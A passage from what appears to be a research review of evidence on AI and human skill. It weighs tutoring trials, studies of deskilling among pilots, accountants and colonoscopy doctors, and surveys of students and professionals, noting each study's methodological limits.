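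But the control group received no extra sessions, while the programme offered up to 18 hours of supervised English practice as well as a chatbot. We can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from each. Students might have improved with a textbook and the same teachers, though probably by less. This is a serious limitation for judging whether AI helps or harms learning, although the combined effect is what matters to a school that would otherwise offer nothing after lessons.

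In addition, 36 percent of the students invited to the programme and 50 percent of the control group missed the final test. De Simone and colleagues found that the effect remained positive under cautious assumptions about the missing students. The result also depends heavily on one large school. Without it, the effect on the overall test, which included questions on AI and digital skills, falls from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations and is only marginally significant. However, some control students attended the sessions, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

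A World Bank team confirmed in December 2025 that the data and code reproduce the published results (*Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots*, 2025). This rules out some calculation errors but doesn't address the missing students or the lack of a comparison programme. De Simone and colleagues also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year. This prediction assumes that each additional session would help as much as the earlier ones did, which a six-week trial can't test.

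### Tutors who approve an AI's messages

The third favourable trial is unusual because teachers checked every AI message before students saw it. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. Eedi runs a mathematics website, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. When students answered a question wrongly, some received a prewritten hint and others chatted with a tutor. In about half of the chats, LearnLM drafted the messages and a qualified teacher approved, edited or replaced each one. In the others, a teacher wrote every message.

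| Help received | Corrected the mistake on the second try | Answered the first question on the next topic correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The last column is the better test of learning, because students answered the question on the next topic before getting any help with it. They did 5.5 percentage points better after a session with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor alone. The plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, so the trial is stronger evidence that the checked AI was about as good as a human tutor than that it was better. Nobody tested the students months later.

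Tutors approved 76.4 percent of the drafts with at most one or two characters changed. When they made changes, they were usually reacting to the students, not correcting a mathematical error. The most common reason, accounting for 44 percent of edits, was that LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience.

The researchers reported only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But they had tutors review just the messages that tutors had already changed, so the review would have missed any mistake a tutor had approved. The true number could still be very low, since the software had the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. Estimating how many errors the tutors missed would require checking a sample of the approved messages too.

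The tutors also seem to have learned from checking LearnLM's drafts. Three of the five interviewed said they had picked up new ways of questioning students, which counts against the idea that overseeing AI always erodes skill. But these were qualified teachers with at least six years' experience, and they still ran some sessions by themselves. A new tutor who had only ever approved drafts might learn less. One of the tutors was already disappointed to get a session without AI suggestions.

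### What separates gains from losses

The trials seem to contradict each other until one looks at what the AI did and what it replaced.

| Trial | What the AI provided | What the comparison group did | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | Answers on request, often wrong | The same problems with books | Worse |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Hints, with correct solutions behind them | The same problems with books | About equal |
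| Liu and colleagues | Correct answers on request | The same problems alone | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | Code or explanations on request | The same tasks with web search | Worse |
| Harvard | One step at a time, with correct solutions behind it | A class with active problem-solving | Better |
| Nigeria | Tutoring, with teachers in the room | No extra sessions | Better |
| Eedi and Google | Guiding questions, checked by a tutor | Chats with a human tutor | At least as good |

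In all the trials where learners did worse, the AI would give complete answers and the comparison group did the same exercises without it, so the learners with AI got less practice. In the favourable trials, the tools left part of the work to learners and replaced something other than solitary practice. The Nigerian programme gave students extra practice.

People did worse after using GPT-5 even though it had the correct solution to every fraction problem, so AI errors don't explain the losses. More accurate models will therefore improve students' practice scores without necessarily teaching them more. Accuracy matters more for a tutor that gives hints, because a hint based on a wrong solution misleads the learner.

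In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) compared hints written by ChatGPT with hints written by human tutors in a trial with 274 participants. Learning gains in algebra and statistics did not differ significantly between the two kinds of hints.

Learners may be less willing to accept hints when they can get an answer elsewhere. The Eedi tutors often had to cut short LearnLM's questions because students were losing interest. In Nigeria and at Harvard, someone supervised the sessions, but a student at home can leave a tutor that gives hints and paste the question into an ordinary chatbot. Shen and Tamkin point out that the main AI services now offer learning modes, but those only help people who turn them on. Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will do much while the temptation to hand over the work remains.

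Employers have more control over the tools people use at work than schools have over the tools students use. A benefits agency could give trainees a version of its drafting tool that asks them for the relevant rule and the key facts before it shows a ruling. GPT Tutor and the Harvard tutor relied on correct answers, which this tool would get from old appeals. The agency would have to accept slower work from trainees. Nobody has tested such a tool on people learning to decide benefit claims.

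### Averages across many studies

Meta-analyses are not necessarily a better guide than a handful of trials, because an average is only as good as the studies behind it. De Simone and colleagues note that reviewers of this research have criticised poorly defined comparison groups, too few objective measures and sample sizes set without calculating how many participants were needed. Pooling many such studies makes the average more precise but doesn't remove the faults they share. If a journal later retracts one of the studies, the average also stays distorted until someone recalculates it without that study.

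The most important thing to check is whether students could still use AI when researchers tested their "learning". If scores with AI counted as learning, GPT Base would have counted as a success in the Turkish experiment. A meta-analysis that mixes assisted and unassisted scores could report a large benefit even if every student had learned less.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects by length of study, type of task, method of assessment or version of the AI model. These factors may still matter, because a real difference can fail to reach significance when few studies fall into a category. The categories also don't separate tools that give answers from tools that give hints, though the individual trials suggest this is one of the main comparisons to make.

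### Never-skilling and longer periods

These trials show that people can learn less from a session when AI does the work, but they don't yet show never-skilling, because students who learn little in a session can still study the material later. The Turkish sessions covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics, and the exam after each one can't show whether students caught up by the end of the year.

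The Nigerian programme lasted six weeks and the Eedi trial seven. Small losses might add up over several years, especially in subjects where each topic builds on the last. Students might also change how they use AI after a few bad exam results. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more than the chat assistant in their trial, since agents need even less from the user. That is plausible, but their trial did not include an agent.

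A direct test would have to follow people into the job. An agency could randomly assign new referees to spend their first year either writing rulings or editing AI drafts, then give both groups the same flawed drafts to check. If the editing group caught as many errors as the writing group, there would be much less reason to worry about never-skilling, at least for that kind of work. That group might catch more, because it would have had more practice at checking.

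There is even less evidence on critical thinking. Solving fractions is a narrow skill, and a quiz on Trio mostly tests knowledge of Trio. The reading questions in Liu and colleagues' third experiment are somewhat closer to a test of critical thinking. Participants had to work out how one writer would respond to another's argument, for example by pointing out that a study of bus lanes had covered too short a period. Someone reviewing a draft ruling needs to notice similar gaps. But the final test had only three multiple-choice questions, and participants took it within minutes of losing access to the AI.

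*GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education* compared trainee chemistry teachers who prepared for class with AI and others who prepared by reading. The AI group had a better attitude to learning and perhaps slightly greater "critical thinking awareness", although that effect was marginal, and being aware of critical thinking is not the same as being good at it. The reading group did better at designing a lesson, which required them to use their judgement.

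## Studies of working professionals after automation

Researchers have tested or interviewed pilots, accountants and doctors who had to work without a tool after using it on the job for years. The trials with students and other learners lasted less than two months, so they can't show the effects of such long use. Most of the professionals once had the skill being studied, so these studies are mainly about deskilling. Only the doctors used AI in the modern sense.

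### Airline pilots

Aviation has the longest record, because regulators needed to know how long a pilot could stop flying before forgetting how. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. They had kept their hand-eye skills well but were much worse at the mental work, such as remembering procedures and keeping track of which steps they had done. Flying rules reflect this difference, since a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

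Airline pilots fly often, but automation does much of the work. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested what 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots could still do without it. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. They flew a NASA simulator into an airport that most had never used, with different systems switched off. A second pilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

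When they flew by hand, the pilots mostly kept to the assigned course, altitude and speed, although only two of them said they ever practised with all the automation off. They did worst when breaking off a landing and climbing away. In one of the two hand-flown set-ups, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

The pilots did worse at navigation. They normally relied on a flight computer that tracks the route and shows it on a map, and none had recently practised navigating by radio beacon alone. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment, but seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Four failed to descend to a height that they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot avoided all these errors.

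The researchers also disabled a warning system and introduced three instrument faults. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong. But when the altimeter lagged, five of them did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. A reviewer might similarly sense that something is wrong with a draft ruling but not know which document to check next.

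About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skill if they follow along while the computer navigates. That is plausible, but pilots who concentrate easily may also navigate better, and 16 pilots are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

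The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same test years earlier. They had all trained with radio beacons, so some decline is likely. But an unfamiliar airport and an unhelpful copilot also made the task harder than a normal flight.

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued non-binding advice encouraging airlines to promote hand-flying when conditions are suitable. Hand-flying was the skill that held up better in the simulator. Casner and colleagues also recommend some extra hand-flying, but they think pilots need more frequent practice at diagnosing faults and navigating.

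### Accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied accountants at a Finnish firm of nearly 1,000 people that had withdrawn software they depended on. The software followed set rules and handled fixed assets, such as buildings, cars and machinery. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) returns to the firm with more interviews.

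This work is difficult because tax rules and ordinary accounting treat the same asset differently. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000 and spreads the cost evenly over ten years in its accounts, at €10,000 a year. If tax rules let it deduct €25,000 in the first year, someone has to record the €15,000 difference and track it as it changes.

The software did this automatically and produced a finished tax report. The firm withdrew it in 2015 to simplify its computer systems. By then the firm had used it for seven years according to the later paper, or more than ten according to the earlier one. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences. One accountant said the staff had not known that the software did this, or that it needed doing. The firm had to call in the software maker's consultants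 to trace the errors and correct the reports.

Although the accountants were legally responsible for these reports, they had stopped checking them and sometimes answered the tax office's questions by pasting in text that the software suggested. The software could show how it reached each figure, but they rarely looked. Knowing that the reasoning was available may even have made them more comfortable about not checking it.

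*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* describes two feedback loops. In the first, an accountant who relies on accurate software sees no reason to follow what it does and gradually loses skill. The task then seems harder, which makes the software more attractive. In the second, managers see good results at lower cost and stop insisting on training. The firm sent one expert user to outside courses, encouraged everyone else to go, and never tested their skills. Each loop strengthened the other, because staff had less reason to learn when managers did not require it, and managers saw no errors to worry them. The expert user left soon after the firm withdrew the software.

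Two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points of the work. Their difficulty was closer to never-skilling, although it became apparent at the same time as their older colleagues' deskilling.

The accountants rebuilt their knowledge by studying the law, working through old client files and reconstructing the software's calculations in Excel. This time managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, roughly two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

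The evidence comes from interviews, and only a few of the 16 people interviewed had done this work themselves. Nobody measured the staff's skill before, during or after the years of automation. The replacement system also required much more manual work in Excel. Unfamiliar methods and a heavier workload could therefore explain some of the staff's trouble, but they don't easily explain why staff were unaware of a whole step in the process.

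The researchers found this one firm by chance while studying automation more generally, so the case can't show how often skill disappears unnoticed.

### Falling detection in Poland

Skill can be measured better in colonoscopy. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems analyse the video as the doctor works and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

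*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

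The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 procedures to 22.4 percent of 648, or about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000 (plausible range 16 to 105). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill that the doctors had built up over an average of 27 years. They averaged about 39 procedures each with AI, or 734 in total, after an initial period that the researchers excluded. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the system. If so, they may still have had the skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the boxes. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which could have helped to test this.

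Patients or working conditions may also have changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study almost doubled. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried.

The results with AI add to this doubt. In the later period, doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures. That was more than they found without it in the same period, but less than the 28.4 percent they had found before it was introduced. If the patients were comparable and the AI helped, the rate would probably have been above 28.4 percent. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the AI could not make up the difference, but a change in the patients would produce the same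 pattern.

The fall was also uneven. It was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back by chance. The rate fell by 15 points among the five female doctors and by 3 among the 14 male doctors. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference, and groups this small can differ a lot by luck.

### No lasting loss in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Together they carried out 5,013 procedures between November 2021 and June 2025.

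The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but experienced doctors did not. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

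Almost all of the gain that the less experienced doctors appear to have kept, from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, comes from a change in who did the procedures. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase, and all three had below-average rates from the start. Because doctors with higher detection rates did more of the work, the group's figure would have risen to 35.8 percent even if every doctor had kept the same rate as in the first phase.

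A study can find no significant change even when there has been a real loss. With about 1,050 procedures by the experienced group in each phase, this study had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a fall of 5 percentage points, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a fall of 3 points.

The less experienced doctors took about two years to complete the phases, and they would normally have improved in that time. Their last patients were also more likely to have polyps, because they were older and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Either the doctors' improvement or the change in patients could have hidden some loss of skill.

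### Comparing the two studies

The odds ratios in the table compare procedures done without AI before and after the doctors were exposed to it. A ratio below 1 means that detection became less likely after exposure.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Finding that counted | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm, by the doctor's estimate |
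| Test without AI | On AI-free days, while doctors still used AI on others | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| Odds ratio (plausible range) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12); less experienced: 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The ranges for experienced doctors overlap, so a moderate loss, with an odds ratio of about 0.8, would fit both studies. That loss would lower a detection rate of 28 percent to about 24 percent.

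Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without the system, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If AI mainly changes how carefully doctors look, they might recover their old habits soon after it is gone. The Polish doctors' days without AI resemble a breakdown of a tool that staff use every day, whereas the Norwegian study is a better guide to what happens when an organisation abandons a tool.

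The outcome measure may matter too. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in this field, notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are very small. Doctors who had stopped searching for tiny growths would have scored lower in Poland but not in Norway, where polyps under 5 millimetres did not count. The Polish data fit this explanation, because the number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed. If it is right, the loss would be less serious for patients, though not necessarily harmless.

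Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI. It did not raise their detection rate, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. If they paid little attention to it, losing it would have had little effect on them. In that case, the Norwegian result would not apply to a benefits office whose staff depend on their tool every day.

A third study complicates the explanation that alternating between working with and without AI causes the loss. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors in Japan did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. In procedures without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates showed no significant change. Like the doctors in Poland, they were still using AI for other patients, but their unassisted detection did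 not fall. As in Norway, though, ordinary learning over a long period could have hidden a loss.

None of these studies compared doctors who used AI with similar doctors who worked over the same months without ever using it. That comparison would show how much detection changed because of different patients, workload or growing experience. A stronger trial would randomly assign doctors, not days, to work with or without AI, then test both groups without it on similar patients. Until someone does this, the Polish result is a reason to monitor how well doctors perform without AI, but not a reliable estimate of how much skill doctors lose.

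### Trainees taught with AI

AI might also teach beginners to look more carefully. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. All had done at least 500 supervised procedures in training. The researchers examined each doctor's first 1,000 procedures after training, all done without AI.

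The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. They also spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although 38 percent of the inspection times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts during training taught them to examine the bowel more closely.

This result is less certain than it looks with 6,000 patients, because it compares only three doctors with three others, and nobody assigned them at random. Before the Norwegian doctors used any AI, their individual rates ranged from 12 to 46 percent. If trainees vary about as much, two groups of three could easily differ by 5 points by chance. The less experienced Norwegians, who had already learned the basics, showed no clear lasting gain from AI.

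The explanation is still plausible and fits the trials in which learners did well with hints. A box on the screen shows a trainee where to look, but the trainee still has to steer the instrument, examine the spot and decide what it is. The trainees also had supervisors. A tool that highlighted a contradiction between two documents in a claimant's file might train a new referee in a similar way.

### What carries over to officials

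Of these professions, accounting is the most like casework, because it involves files, complicated rules and legal responsibility for a document that software has prepared. But nobody tested the accountants' skill. The best measurements come from colonoscopy, which is much less like casework.

The pilots' results suggest that officials have reason to worry, since their work depends almost entirely on the kind of mental skill that the pilots retained less well in the simulator. How much practice officials lose depends on the tool. A judge who receives a risk score still hears the case and makes the decision, much as a doctor still examines the bowel, but a referee who receives a finished ruling is more like the accountants, whose software did nearly the whole job.

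Officials' skill is also harder to measure than doctors'. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth is an adenoma, so a clinic can calculate a meaningful detection rate for each doctor. An inspectorate could count how often each food inspector finds a violation, but the count depends on which restaurants the inspector visits, and an inspector can raise it by reporting trivial faults. Bail judges are harder still to assess because researchers can see how defendants behave on release only if the judge releases them (the selective labels problem).

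There is little direct evidence on how AI use affects unassisted skill, and most of it comes from medicine. Sánchez reviewed research on doctors only and found one eligible study, the Polish one, of their unassisted performance after routine AI use. Sánchez treats its result as a hypothesis for further research. The records from Allegheny County, Kentucky and Sweden cover decisions that officials made with an algorithm available, so they do not show how well the same people decided cases after losing access to it.

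In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge decided some cases without the risk score, much as the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days. Researchers could compare those decisions with ones the judge made before the trial began. A single judge's decisions would be weak evidence, but larger trials of this kind could show whether officials' unassisted decisions change as they get used to a tool.

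### Keeping skills in use

To counter AI deskilling, researchers most often propose that people regularly work without AI and that employers test their unassisted skill. The evidence that either works is weak. In June 2026, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American for its article *Is AI ruining our skills?* that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

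The Polish study is a discouraging example of scheduled work without AI. After the clinics introduced the system, the doctors still did 47 percent of the procedures in the study without it. If AI caused the fall in detection, that much regular practice did not prevent it. If the doctors still had the skill but were paying less attention, more practice may be the wrong remedy. Showing them their detection rates on AI-free days might work better, but the study did not test this.

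Practice also has to include the part of the job the tool now does. Casner and colleagues doubt that steering by hand while following the computer's cues is enough to keep pilots good at reading their instruments. For a referee, useful practice would mean doing some of the legal research without the tool.

Airline pilots already have recurrent training, and seven of the 16 in the simulator said that this training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings. Those seven handled the three faults no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Similarly, an agency that planted the same wrong citation in every test would probably teach its reviewers to find little besides that citation.

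The accountants' experience suggests that a test should also check whether people know which steps are needed without being prompted. The accountants had forgotten, or never known, that a step existed, and asking them to calculate the difference between the two sets of figures would have revealed that step to them. A better test would give an official a complete closed file and ask for a decision, without listing the points to check.

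In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, researchers Jacob Sherson and Janet Rafner propose that organisations track people's abilities as well as the technology's performance. Their framework includes workers' confidence in using AI and whether they feel safe speaking up. These are worth knowing, but they can't replace a test of skill, because workers may not be concerned until the software is gone, as happened with the accountants.

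Detecting a loss of skill takes many cases. Suppose officials decide 80 percent of closed cases correctly without AI, and an agency wants a good chance of noticing a fall to 75 percent. It would need roughly 1,100 decisions in each round of testing, or 22 from each of 50 officials. A large agency could manage that, but 22 cases are too few to measure one person's skill precisely. An official who is usually right 80 percent of the time could easily score anywhere from about 63 to 97 percent. Managers could use the results to judge whether the office as a whole was losing skill, but not to discipline individuals.

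The agency could test whether scheduled practice helps by randomly choosing half its offices, having staff there decide some cases each month without AI, and giving every office the same test a year later. It should also have staff review some flawed AI drafts to see whether the practice improves their checking.

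## Surveys of students, workers and officials

Surveying officials takes much less staff time than testing them on a thousand closed cases. Surveys are the best source on how many people use AI, whether they say they check it and whether they worry about losing skill. They can't establish that AI has caused a loss of skill, because most collect answers about AI use and thinking habits only once, and few include a test.

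### Student use and worry

Nearly all UK undergraduates now use AI. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, surveys about a thousand of them each year. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) found that the share using generative AI for assessed work had risen from 53 to 88 percent in a year. *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) put the share at 94 percent in the next survey. Counting all purposes, 95 percent used AI, up from 66 percent in 2024, according to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*.

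In these figures, a student who once asked AI for an explanation counts the same as one who hands in an essay it wrote. Only about 50 of the 1,054 students in the latest survey did not use AI, and people who avoid something so common are probably unusual in other ways. Researchers therefore mostly have to compare heavy users with light ones.

The Decoder reports that roughly half of students see AI as beneficial, while others fear losing the ability to think independently. Teachers may be more pessimistic, at least in the US. Education Next's *AI Didn't Destroy Critical Thinking. We Did* cites a national survey of university teachers' forecasts, in which 95 percent expected AI to make students rely on it too much and 90 percent expected it to weaken critical thinking.

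### Trust, use and reflection

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, asked whether routine use of AI is associated with weaker thinking habits. In spring 2025 they surveyed 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities. Students rated their agreement with statements about their trust in AI, their use of it and their approach to coursework, but did not take a test.

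The quarter of students who used AI most reported the least reflection, critical thinking and need to understand why an answer works. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand.

Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and also reported less of all three habits. Prior experience with AI did not seem to be protective, since the links did not differ significantly between more and less experienced students. But each group had only about 150 students, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference.

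Choudhuri and colleagues analysed the answers with a statistical model in which they assumed that trust in AI leads students to use it more, and that use weakens each thinking habit. The software estimates how strong each link is, but not which way it runs. The answers could look just the same if students who rarely reflect turn to AI more often, and come to trust it because they use it so much.

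A good fit between the model and the data therefore doesn't show which variable influences which. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, but much of their paper calls them effects. At least one printed result also contains an error, since the estimated indirect effect of trust on reflection, −0.39, lies outside its own plausible range of −0.54 to −0.45.

### Do less motivated students use AI more?

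Weaker or less motivated students may use AI more. Suppose 500 motivated students score 80 on a test of reflection and 500 less motivated students score 60, and AI has no effect on anyone. If 30 percent of the motivated students and 70 percent of the others use AI heavily, a survey would show heavy users averaging 66 and the rest 74, an eight-point gap that AI did not cause.

Some evidence supports this explanation. The people who ignored the chatbot in Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment were probably more motivated or more able to begin with. Choudhuri's results fit the explanation less well, because the heavy users were keen on technology and confident with computers, although people who like technology can still have little interest in a chemistry assignment.

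In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) avoided the problem by randomly assigning 211 undergraduates to different study conditions. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could use only traditional resources. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later.

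Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those without it on the first test and 3.9 points higher a week later, when those without it averaged 50 percent. The students who had access to AI also wrote better essays in the second session, when they worked without it. In the earlier trials, by contrast, learners who could get complete answers learned less. One likely reason for the difference is that both groups spent about the same time on the task, but students with AI spent more of it reading and searching and less writing.

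How students used AI may matter too. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61 percent of users worked with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9 percent had it do the work for them. The gains lasted for the first group and faded for the second. But students chose their own approach, so motivation could also explain the difference, and the second group probably had fewer than ten people.

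The trial is evidence against the idea that using a chatbot always harms learning. It doesn't rule out Choudhuri's worry, which concerns habits that form over months of routine use. Even a study that followed students for years might not settle the question, because some students might turn to AI after they had begun to struggle. The influence could also run both ways, with unmotivated students using AI more and losing practice as a result.

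### Workers who check instead of doing

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They collected 936 real examples of its use. For each example, they asked whether the person had thought critically and whether doing so took more or less effort than it would have without AI.

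People said they had thought critically in 59 percent of the examples. They were less likely to say so when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, so a 60 percent chance would fall to about 43 percent. General trust in AI made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in the particular task.

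People were more likely to report critical thinking when they felt confident that they could do the task themselves or judge the AI's output. People who generally reflected on their work were also more likely to report it, which fits the view that some differences between users come from habits they already had.

Workers said their effort shifted from doing tasks to overseeing them. They spent less time finding information and more time verifying it, or less time writing and more time fitting the AI's text to its purpose. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws had to check them by hand because it tended to make things up. Still, evaluating the work took less effort with AI in 55 percent of the relevant examples and more in only 16 percent.

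Officials in a benefits office would recognize the reasons people gave for not thinking critically. Forty-four mentioned a lack of time, including a sales representative with a daily quota. Fifty-eight said they had trouble checking the output, often because they didn't know the subject well enough. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns left verification to another part of the team, and an official who knows that a colleague will review a file later has the same reason to skip the check.

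Workers who check AI output less may be using their time well if the AI is very good at the task, such as correcting grammar. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the AI's output was correct or whether anyone's skill had changed. They found that people sometimes confused using less effort with thinking less critically, which makes the answers harder to interpret.

### A widely cited correlation

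Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and reported that frequent AI users were worse at critical thinking, partly because they handed more mental work to tools. The paper's measures and statistics are too weak to show that AI erodes thinking, though people often cite it as evidence of this.

Gerlich recruited participants through social media, and 48 percent had doctorates, so they were very unlike the general public. Gerlich says the questionnaire drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established 50-item test. But the questionnaire had only 23 questions, including those on age, education and AI use. Most of the questions asked participants to rate themselves from "never" to "always" or from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

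*Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, from the teaching centre at UMPI, a US university, summarises a February 2026 critique by a writer called Pookins. Pookins objects that the survey measured beliefs about thinking instead of performance, and that questions meant to measure different things overlapped. If one question asks how often someone relies on AI and another asks how often they use a device to solve problems, the answers will almost certainly correlate strongly. Pookins also suspects that AI wrote the paper, but these measurement problems matter even if a person wrote it.

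The published results are also inconsistent. The correlation between AI use and critical thinking is −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. The text cites an analysis to show that critical thinking scores differ with AI use, but the results table has no row for AI use.

In *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025), the journal replaced a table that had duplicated another one and reported that the conclusions were unaffected. But the new table's results for education and gender still match the other table's, to within rounding. The match is hard to explain, because one table describes critical thinking scores and the other describes how often people do mentally demanding activities. Gerlich's conclusion could still be true, but the paper is poor evidence for it.

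### Doctors, nurses and civil servants

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (June 2026) found that 77 percent of US doctors and 70 percent of nurses were concerned about deskilling. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 203 doctors and 152 nurses in March 2026. With samples this small, the gap between the two professions could be due to chance.

The survey asked these people how concerned they were about "deskilling". Scientific American described them as worried about losing their own skills, which is narrower. Patients answered the same question, and 68 percent of them were concerned, although they have no clinical skills to lose. Many doctors may therefore have been thinking of colleagues or trainees. eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) reports that deskilling was also a top concern in a larger American Medical Association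 survey, which had nearly 1,700 respondents.

Clinicians are using AI more despite this concern. The share of doctors who used it at work at least weekly rose from 38 to 74 percent in a year, and the share of nurses rose from 46 to 70 percent. Much of this use is so recent that any loss of skill has had little time to show, so the answers probably reflect what people expect and have read more than what they have noticed in themselves.

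Wolters Kluwer also reports that 77 percent of clinicians verify AI output, mostly by looking in trusted databases or following links to sources. The company sells one of the databases it names, UpToDate, so it benefits from the message that AI needs checking against such a source. The figure doesn't measure how often clinicians check or how many errors they find. Among clinicians, 73 percent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was clinically valid without consulting anything else. That confidence may be misplaced, because wrong suggestions often misled even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

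There seems to be no comparable published survey of how often civil servants check AI output. Such a survey would be cheap, but officials asked in general whether they verify drafts would tend to say yes whether or not they do, because checking is their job. It would be better to ask whether they opened the original file for the last draft they signed, which source they looked up and what they changed. The agency could then compare the answers with its computer logs.

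### What people know about their own skill

People often rate their own skill inaccurately, as the Turkish trial of GPT Base showed. The Decoder describes a case study in which medical students who relied only on AI, with no human feedback, performed worst but felt most confident.

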